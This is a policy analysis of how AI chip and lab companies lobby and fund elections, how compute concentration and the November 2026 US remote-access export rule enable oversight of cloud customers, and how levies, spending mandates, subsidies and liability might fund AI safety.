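Nvidia makes enough operating profit in under four minutes to cover its quarterly lobbying bill. Anthropic spent almost as much on lobbying that quarter, despite making an operating loss. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Lobbying costs so little compared with these companies' budgets that a lab funded by investors can keep up with the most profitable chipmaker in the world.

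The lobbying filings from Nvidia and the two labs add up to about $5.8 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting rules, since Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying while the labs use the one in the lobbying law. POGO may also have counted fees to outside firms separately.

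Infobae's totals for Nvidia, about $6 million in 2025 and $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, also seem to use the wider count. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025. That is close to the $5 million Senator Banks accused Huang of spending against his bill, although the filing covers all of Nvidia's lobbying that year.

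By every count, Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, when the company started winning on export controls. It spent even more in 2026 but was losing by the end of the year. The totals don't show how much it spent lobbying on chip sales to China, because they also cover 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy.

### Election money

AI-backed committees, split into two rival networks, spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which favours stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

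The main donors were lab executives and investors, not chipmakers or cloud companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also backs it. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First and barred it from spending the money on elections. This condition restricts less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

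Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and his company SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic. He is the only very large donor who is also a compute supplier, but his political interests go well beyond chips.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost. Brockman then dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, after an outcry from OpenAI's employees. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them held safe seats, so this is weak evidence of its influence. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

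Supporting the technology industry may even have hurt some candidates. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Republicans lost both chambers, and two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Many other issues affected the election, so the loss doesn't show that AI money backfired, but it does make it hard to argue that AI money bought the result.

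The networks spent this money mainly on fights over model regulation rather than compute, although Anthropic has listed chip export controls among the causes its gift supports.

### How few suppliers can make regulation easier

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI is easier to regulate because so few companies supply the chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but only one user can hold a chip at a time, and governments can count chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The supply chain is narrow beyond Nvidia and TSMC too, since only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

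In their account, a government that controls one of these points can see who is building large systems, because the supplier knows its customers. It can also allocate compute, for instance by steering chips towards safety research or away from a rival state, and enforce rules by cutting off whoever breaks them. They warn that the same powers could harm privacy and concentrate control in a few hands, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

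The US government enforced the H20 restriction by telling one company to stop selling. It did not have to find any Chinese buyers, and the company bore the loss. With fifty chipmakers of similar size, officials would have had to notify each one and then look for any that had ignored the restriction. Fleet Intelligence is a similar case. When Congress wanted to know where the chips were, it could summon one chief executive, and his company changed its customers' terms before he testified.

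A dominant supplier makes a new rule harder to adopt because it would bear most of the cost and so has a strong reason to fight, as Nvidia did with some success in 2025. If hundreds of small chipmakers shared the cost, each would be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. But the GAIN AI Act was unusual in that its likely winners, the big cloud companies, were also few and rich. A rule that protects the public from a dangerous model has no beneficiary like Microsoft to argue for it.

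Concentration also helps a government most when Nvidia sells a chip. The chips then spread across many countries to server makers, resellers and cloud companies, some as new and little known as Megaspeed was. Location checks would let officials follow them further, but if Nvidia writes the tracking software, the government will still depend on Nvidia to learn where the chips are.

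## Whether cloud providers gain or lose by checking and reporting customers

Nvidia sees little of what happens to its chips once a buyer has installed them, but the company that runs the data centre knows who rents them, how many, and for how long. Governments could therefore require cloud providers to do some of the checking for them, as they already require banks to do. But a provider that finds a forbidden customer has to give up that customer's rent, so how carefully it checks will depend partly on how much rent it could lose.

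### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four things a compute provider could do for a regulator. It could secure its data centres so that nobody steals a model from them, and keep records of who used how much compute. It could verify customers' identities and compare what they say about their work with what the machines are doing. It could also enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Providers already collect much of the information this would take:

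| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify some of it | Who the customer claims to be |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing, and customers can hardly falsify it | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Probably whether the customer is training a model or running one |
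| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and the model itself | Usually not, by design | What the model was trained on, and which tests the lab ran |

Billing records alone can sometimes show that a customer has not done a reportable training run on a provider's machines. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10^25. The provider would know, without looking at any code, that this customer had not exceeded the threshold on those machines. A customer who rented 20,000 for the same period could have exceeded it, and the provider would have to ask. Customers could still split a large run among several providers, so providers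 would need to compare records.

Telling training apart from other work is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, but the test data was much cleaner than data from a real cloud. Suppose 20 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are large training runs and the software is wrong 5 percent of the time. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 harmless jobs. Few customers rent thousands of chips, so a provider can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only those who do.

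The gap at the bottom of the table matters most for safety. A provider can confirm that a lab carried out a huge training run, but not that the lab tested the resulting model for deception. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing, which could let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest, will eventually help. For the same reason, a provider can close an account today but can't block one dangerous model within it. The provider's security will stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

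### Four measures that are not in force

Before November 2026 the US government and members of Congress had put forward four measures on cloud customers or large training runs:

| Measure | What it would do, or did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Make US cloud firms verify foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models | Apparently never made final |
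| Reporting duties under the 2023 executive order | Made developers report large training runs and safety tests, and owners of large computing clusters report their size and location | Ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control remote use of chips as it controls their export | Passed the House in January 2026, not law |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Let cloud firms report suspicious customers to Commerce voluntarily | A bill, not law |

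The 2024 proposal rested on two executive orders. Trump's January 2021 order called for the identity checks, and Biden's 2023 order added the reports on training. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the basis for the reports but not for the checks. Even if Commerce had finished the rule, it would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American customers, since an American lab could also train a dangerous model. They also noted that nobody had specified how the government would verify what developers reported under Biden's order.

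Current law stops cloud firms from disclosing customers' records to the government, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), so a firm that reports a customer it suspects of working for a foreign military takes a legal risk. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar wrote the Cloud Security Act to remove that risk. Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the description of it mentions only voluntary reports. A provider that reports voluntarily may lose a customer and earns nothing directly, so the bill would mainly help firms that already want to report.

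Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. Such a rule binds companies while the department is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting the same chips in third countries.

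The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, by the count in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Since the limit is fixed and chips keep improving, it will cover rentals of fewer and fewer chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, now formally rescinded, would have let a customer buy more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

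Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers across several sites, because it applies to all data centres that share work over a network, taken together.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the rule, the sender is expected to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the sender knew, unless the sender resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre may therefore have to ask what its customers' customers are doing.

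The duties fall on sellers and operators alike:

| Who | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Seller of chips or servers | Obtain the data centre's customer checks, get a licence if it knows of access above the limit, and warn unlicensed recipients that a later change of use may need one |
| Operator of a data centre outside the US | Check who owns its customers, and get a licence before giving covered companies access above the limit |
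| Operator that was already above the limit | Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions |
| Seller to a US-owned recipient in one of five named countries | Send Commerce a monthly report on the parties, quantities and performance of the chips |

An operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even if the chips were legal when they arrived, an operator needs authorisation if it later starts renting them to covered companies above the limit. Most of these readings come from law firms that sell compliance advice and so have a reason to stress how much the rules require, but the readings agree on the main duties.

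Commerce sees a high risk that chips sent to the five named countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) will end up with forbidden buyers. Advanced chips going there need a licence whatever the data centre does with them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to the monthly reports. An American hyperscaler can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. But the 12 million TPP limit has no exemption for American operators, so the hyperscaler still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers there. Chips bound for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals that involve only approved companies.

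Data centres may exceed the limit if covered companies use them only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show each user, and if the seller reports the arrangement to Commerce. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations, could presumably use this exemption. Someone would then have to check that the chips were being used to recommend videos and not to train a chatbot, and a provider usually can't see which.

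The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent more compute in Virginia than in Malaysia without needing a licence under this rule. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia data centre.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

The Commerce Department used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it doubted its own authority. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the department can impose all of the new rule without legislation. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over issuing it.

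Commerce also says that a 2023 rule has always required a licence to supply chips to a data centre where a covered company uses more than half of the compute, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Companies had little reason to read the rule that way, given the department's earlier advice, and a court might reject Commerce's reading.

Nvidia had already told data-centre operators in early November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That condition fits the older rule but is much looser than the new one. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have met it while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

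Customer checks have also appeared in chip sales. The US Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200 exports, published in the Federal Register, required Chinese buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users.

All of these checks concern a customer's nationality rather than the danger its models pose. A provider must find out whether a customer's parent company is in Beijing, but not whether an American lab has tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons. A government could add such a condition using the same records and the same threat of losing chips.

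### The calculation for a large provider and a small one

Whether checking pays depends on what happens if the provider doesn't check. Let *L* be the margin it loses by refusing a forbidden customer, and *C* the cost of its checks. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch it serving that customer, *F* the penalty, and *H* the harm to its reputation. Checking pays if

*p* × (*F* + *H*) > *L* + *C*.

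Curlew and Plover are invented companies with data centres in Malaysia. Curlew is a hyperscaler with yearly sales of $100 billion and an operating profit of $35 billion. Plover rents out AI chips and has yearly sales of $100 million and a profit of $5 million. Each has one customer that is secretly Chinese-owned and pays $20 million a year for 1,000 H100s, which is above the limit.

A provider that drops this customer still pays for the machines. It saves only electricity and upkeep, say 15 percent of the rent, so each month the machines sit idle costs it about $1.4 million. Curlew finds a new tenant in one month and Plover in three. Curlew spends $20 million a year checking its large customers, and Plover spends $1 million.

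American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export transaction. If officials counted a year's rent as the value, the fine could reach $40 million. Plover's owners have only $30 million in the business, so they can't lose more than that. A scandal would also cost Curlew $350 million of profit on government contracts, while Plover has no such contracts.

| $ million | Curlew | Plover |
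|---|---|---|
| Lost margin, *L* | 1.4 | 4.25 |
| Cost of checks, *C* | 20 | 1 |
| Total cost of checking | 21.4 | 5.25 |
| Penalty, *F* | 40 | 30 |
| Harm to reputation, *H* | 350 | 0 |
| Total loss if caught | 390 | 30 |
| Chance of being caught above which checking pays | 5.5% | 17.5% |

Checking costs Curlew less than a thousandth of its yearly profit, and it pays if the chance of being caught not checking is above about one in 18. For Plover, checking costs more than a year's profit, and the chance has to be above about one in six. One empty row of machines hurts Plover so much because its margin is thin, and its small size limits how much a penalty can deter its owners.

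Actual fines tend to be well below the maximum. In 2023 Seagate, a maker of disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences, or 27 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate the fine in the example would be about $5.5 million. Plover would then gain from checking only if its chance of being caught otherwise were at least 96 percent. Curlew's threshold would rise only slightly, to 6 percent, because government contracts matter far more to it than the fine.

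The threshold also depends on the state of the market. While chips are scarce, Plover might find a new tenant within a month, perhaps at a higher price, which would cut its threshold to 8 percent under the original penalty. In a glut that left the machines empty for six months, the threshold would be 32 percent. Providers will therefore find it easiest to be strict while compute is short, and a rule that works in 2026 may need larger penalties or more inspections later.

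The November rule requires chip sellers to ask about a buyer's customer checks before shipping. If Plover can't show its checks, a seller that ships to it anyway risks breaking the law. Suppose Plover's next order of chips would earn it $6 million. Its checks cost $5.25 million, so they would pay for themselves even if nobody ever inspected Plover. For a small firm that wants to grow and can't buy chips from a less careful seller, the threat of being refused chips for not answering is probably a stronger incentive than any fine.

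### Other reasons to comply or resist

Checks also protect a provider when a customer deceives it. If a shell company in Singapore hides its Chinese owner well, the provider's records help show that it did not know about the owner. A provider that avoids asking loses this protection, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under the export rules.

Large providers may also welcome checks that burden their rivals. In the example, Curlew's checks cost 0.02 percent of its sales and Plover's cost 1 percent. The licence exclusion in the five named countries gives American companies a further advantage. But the limit doesn't affect the smallest firms. An independent operator with 700 H100s can't exceed it, while a hyperscaler's linked data centres may count as one very large site.

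Reporting customers could also lose cloud providers business, because privacy is part of what they sell. Microsoft proposed in 2017 that technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" that would not side with governments in cyberattacks. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. A European bank or ministry might reasonably worry that records kept for AI regulation would be used for other purposes. Europe's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Limiting the reporting duty to customers with enough chips for frontier work would reduce this worry, because it would cover only a few companies.

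Checks are also technically difficult. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share the same hardware, that work can move between connected sites, and that intermediaries can hide who receives the compute. A provider would need engineers as well as lawyers to work out how much TPP its Chinese-owned customers were using.

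Customers can also leave a provider that checks them. The 2024 proposal covered American cloud firms, so a foreign customer who disliked the questions could have rented American chips from a provider elsewhere. The November rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so that customer would have to find a provider that has Chinese chips or ignores the rule. Governments that attract data centres may not want to check closely whether providers comply. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce says it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, and that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

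The most difficult case for safety is a provider that partly owns its largest customer. Heim and colleagues warn that such a provider has an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, since both companies profit from fast progress. Losing one month of its $11-billion-a-year contract with Anthropic would cost Amazon about $900 million in sales, more than twice Curlew's whole loss from being caught. So a penalty large enough to make a provider drop a hidden Chinese tenant would do little to make it report a lab like Anthropic. A company that owns both the cloud and the lab, as Google does, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistle-blowers, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

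### What happened when banks had to check

For decades, American banks have had to verify who their customers are, keep records, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell customers that a report was filed. Cloud providers have no comparable protection for reports about AI.

The cost falls more heavily on small firms. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), examined eleven banks and found that compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1 percent at the largest. The example shows the same pattern, though the gap between Curlew and Plover is far wider.

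Banks have also reported far more than investigators can use. In a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, a median of 4 percent of suspicious-activity reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and a report that draws no follow-up can still be useful later, so the share of useful reports may be higher. But Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows with an economic model that if fines for missing a launderer are high enough, banks will report almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. A cloud rule with heavy fines for each missed customer would risk the same result, especially if providers relied on software that raises hundreds of false alarms.

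Some banks stopped serving risky customers altogether. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three quarters of the large international banks surveyed said they had been cutting back on accounts for foreign banks, partly because of compliance costs. Cloud providers have a similar incentive under the November rule, because turning away every customer with Chinese connections is cheaper than tracing who owns each one. Turning them all away would satisfy Commerce but also hurt harmless firms in Singapore or Malaysia.

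Anti-money-laundering checks have probably not stopped much crime. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), estimates that the system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. The estimate is rough because money laundering is hard to measure, and it leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. Frontier compute should be easier to police than money, since millions of people move suspicious sums but only a few companies can rent 10,000 chips. A threshold of 758 chips would be harder to police because many more customers can reach it.

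A profitable company can be punished for spending too little on checks, as TD Bank's American business was. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said its managers had kept the compliance budget flat from year to year even as profits and risks grew, and that about 92 percent of its transaction volume had gone unmonitored for six years. The bank could easily have afforded better checks. Regulators also capped the assets of its American retail banks at $434 billion, which may hurt the bank more than the fine because it limits future business. A ban on buying new chips would limit a cloud provider's business in a similar way.

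## Taxes, levies and mandates that would pay for safety

The largest AI profits are Nvidia's, while much of the safety work takes place in labs that make no steady profit. No US federal law moves money from those profits to that work. Congress could tax chips and spend the revenue on safety. It could also order labs to spend more, pay for their safety compute, or make accidents cost them more. In each case, the company that pays may shift the cost to someone else.

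### A 1 percent levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales

Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, could fund safety research (Stanford GSB, 2026). His own estimates would justify spending far more than a small tax could raise. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even without counting benefits to future generations. For the United States, that is a little over $300 billion a year, or about four times Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter. The amount worth spending depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

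A much smaller levy of 1 percent on Nvidia's data-centre revenue would raise about $4.3 billion a year, based on the $107.6 billion the company took in during the quarter to October 2026. That is more than twice what the thirteen philanthropic funders in Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. It is less than the $6.8 billion in federal tax breaks that Nvidia received in 2025, according to figures cited in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026).

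Who would pay the $4.3 billion depends on the market for chips. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to supply:

| Market for chips | Price after the levy | Buyers pay | Chipmakers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is fixed, and buyers already pay all they are willing to | $100.00 | 0 | $4.3 billion |
| Nvidia can expand output, and each extra dollar on the price loses it the same number of sales | $100.13 | $0.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
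| Many chipmakers compete and sell at cost (here $100) | $101.01 | $4.3 billion | 0 |

In the middle case, keeping 99 cents of each dollar affects Nvidia's choice of price just as a rise in the chip's cost from $25 to $25.25 would. With that kind of demand, a monopolist raises its price by half of any increase in cost, so Nvidia would charge 13 cents more. With other kinds of demand, Nvidia could pass on more.

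A tax on rent alone would fall entirely on Nvidia's owners, because the price that maximizes profit before the tax also maximizes it after. But officials would have to measure the rent, and Nvidia would dispute their figure. In a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, Ben Ansell proposes an international tax on tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. If that fails, he suggests an "AI unearned rents tax", according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026).

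For now Nvidia can't make enough chips for its customers, so it would probably pay most of a 1 percent levy. But Microsoft's lobbying for priority over Chinese buyers in 2025 suggests that Nvidia has been charging less than the shortage would allow, and the levy would give it an excuse to raise prices. As chipmakers add capacity, more of the cost would reach cloud companies and labs. Even if the full cost were passed on, Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter would have risen by at most $99 million, or 0.6 percent of its revenue.

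Google and Amazon design some of the chips in their own data centres. A levy on chip sales would not cover those chips and would give both companies another reason to buy less from Nvidia. Congress could instead charge by total processing performance, but officials would then have to count the chips that companies make for their own use.

### The government's cut of China sales

The US government has already claimed a share of some Nvidia sales, starting with the 15 percent of H20 sales in China that it negotiated in 2025. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a problem the Tax Policy Center raised at the time. An order of 14 January 2026 avoids this ban by charging a 25 percent duty when chips enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the duty can be charged on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Chips that stay in American data centres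 are exempt, according to TechSpot. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the duty is still a tax on exports.

None of this money is tied to safety. A speaker on the Tax Notes podcast complained that nobody knew whether the 2025 share would pay down debt or fund other spending. Customs duties normally go to the Treasury's general fund. One Wall Street estimate put the revenue from the 2025 deal at about $2 billion, less than half of what the 1 percent levy would raise. The later duty on the H200 has probably raised very little, because Nvidia has stopped selling that chip in China.

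Congress could set such money aside for a specific purpose. A 1935 law gives the Agriculture Department a sum equal to 30 percent of customs receipts, and most of that sum now pays for children's meals. A safety fund tied to chip sales would share a weakness with the China deal, since whoever depends on the revenue has a reason to want more sales.

The ban on export taxes would also complicate a levy on Nvidia's foreign sales. A tax on its profits would avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that Congress may tax an exporter's net income.

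### Taxes on labs, for other purposes

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly to help workers. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI companies on tokens or on revenue, whichever yields more. The money would fund a new agency that creates jobs, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren also want to spend AI tax revenue on workers.

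Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax requiring OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to transfer half their shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million of AI receipts, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion at the offer price. With a stake that large, the government would gain from a higher share price and lose from any long safety delay it ordered. The bill was referred to the Finance Committee on 18 June, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

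Revenue taxes fall on the companies with the least profit. Labs that lose money owe no corporate income tax, as Ramzanali notes of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but they would still owe a tax on revenue. A 1% tax on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $330 million, raising its operating loss by a quarter unless it passed some of the tax on to customers.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose charging customers a token tax at the point of sale, so that a country collects money where people use AI even if the model runs elsewhere. They think governments could enforce the tax with the same tools they use to monitor compute. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that officials could agree on what counts as one token.

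Economists who oppose compute taxes mostly object to them as a way of raising general revenue. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, says they discourage the investment that makes AI cheaper, and compares them to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood prefer taxing final AI services to taxing productive capital. Korinek, who has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, says in a related paper that he does not analyse taxes meant to reduce risk. These objections therefore don't rule out a levy that funds something the market undersupplies.

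Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that a tax which slows AI sharply raises little money, while one that raises a lot barely slows it. A safety levy avoids this conflict if its only purpose is to raise money. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that investment would move abroad. A 1 percent levy would probably drive little investment abroad, but a higher rate would drive more.

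### A third of the research budget

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No country is known to require this. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has made a similar proposal for compute, with minimum shares for customers and for safety research that labs carry out transparently.

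A spending rule takes no money from Nvidia. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, and a third of that is $2.2 billion. Buying that much additional compute for safety would have used 63 percent of the lab's free cash flow. The lab would more likely have moved compute from capability research to safety.

The table shows how the three racing labs in Gan's model respond to a required safety share:

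| Required safety share | Share the labs choose for capability research | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 54% |

The last row is unrealistic because labs in the model ignore customer revenue. A real lab with compute bills due would keep serving customers, so it would have less room to speed up.

The most common objection to a spending rule is that labs would relabel ordinary work as safety. Suppose a lab called Dunlin spends $90 million on research, including $10 million on alignment, $15 million on teaching its models to follow instructions and $5 million on abuse filters. If the rule requires labs to spend a third of their research budget on safety and counts all three, Dunlin already complies without hiring anyone.

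China gives tax cuts to companies whose research spending passes a threshold. Zhao Chen and colleagues, in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24 percent of the research spending these companies reported. Relabelling made the policy less effective but not useless. It could be a bigger problem for AI safety spending, because the same project can make a model both safer and more capable.

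A narrow list of eligible work would help, and so would requiring labs to publish that work, since outsiders could then judge whether it concerned safety. Labs would resist publishing anything useful to rivals. A levy mostly avoids the problem, because a grantmaker who doesn't work for the lab decides what to pay for.

### Subsidies that end up buying speed

Governments could also give labs compute that only safety researchers may use. Dunlin and its rival Sanderling each have $300 million and choose to spend $100 million on speed and $200 million on safety. Suppose each receives $50 million of safety-only compute. Each can then move some of its own safety money into speed. The best split for each lab is still one dollar on speed for every two on safety, so its speed spending rises to about $117 million and its safety spending, including the gift, to about $233 million. In effect, a third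 of the gift goes to speed, and the chance that the winner's model is safe stays at two thirds. The restriction would not affect how the labs split their resources until the gift exceeded $600 million, twice each lab's own budget.

That result depends on the assumption that safety gets harder in proportion to speed. But with any subsidy to a lab that already does safety work, the lab can move its own money to other work. A grant to a university avoids this problem because the university has no frontier model to speed up.

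Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful lab can backfire. In their simulations, one of two labs buys all its compute at half price. If that lab fears a disaster somewhat more than its rival does, the discount gives it an advantage, and the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. The careful lab's extra safety may not make up for this. In many cases it is better to give the discount to the less careful lab, which then feels less pressure to rush, while its careful rival won't cut safety much to compete.

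If one lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, the advice changes, and it is better to help the other lab. A discount is risky when the difference between labs is small, as with the Future of Life Institute's grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI. The paper suggests studying discounts given only in return for a commitment to safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* compares fines with subsidies for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice. Under the same assumptions as before (*β* equal to 1), a travel agency uses 41 percent more safety data if either a fine doubles the cost of accidents or a subsidy halves the price of safety data. The fine reduces the agency's profit, while the subsidy raises it at the public's expense.

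Subsidising the lab that provides the model may do less. If the agencies already do some safety training and the lab's data is only moderately useful to them, halving the lab's costs makes it use four times as much safety data. The agencies then cut their own training by an equivalent amount, so the chatbots end up no safer. Nikita Tsoy suggests the regulator could pay for part of a subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit, though his model assumes perfect enforcement.

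### Windfalls and liability

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. One example of a windfall was profit above about 1 percent of the world's yearly output. A company that expects never to earn that much gives up little by signing, which makes the promise easier to get. But 1 percent of world output is now around $1.2 trillion, roughly four times Nvidia's current annual rate of operating profit, so a company bound by the clause at that threshold would owe nothing today. No frontier lab is publicly known to have signed such a clause. The proposal aimed to share AI's benefits widely, so safety research would be only one possible use of the money.

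Liability makes a lab pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to spend on safety beforehand. The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the lab owns. Suppose a lab with $200 billion in assets has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the lab's own expected loss is only $200 million, because it can lose at most $200 billion.

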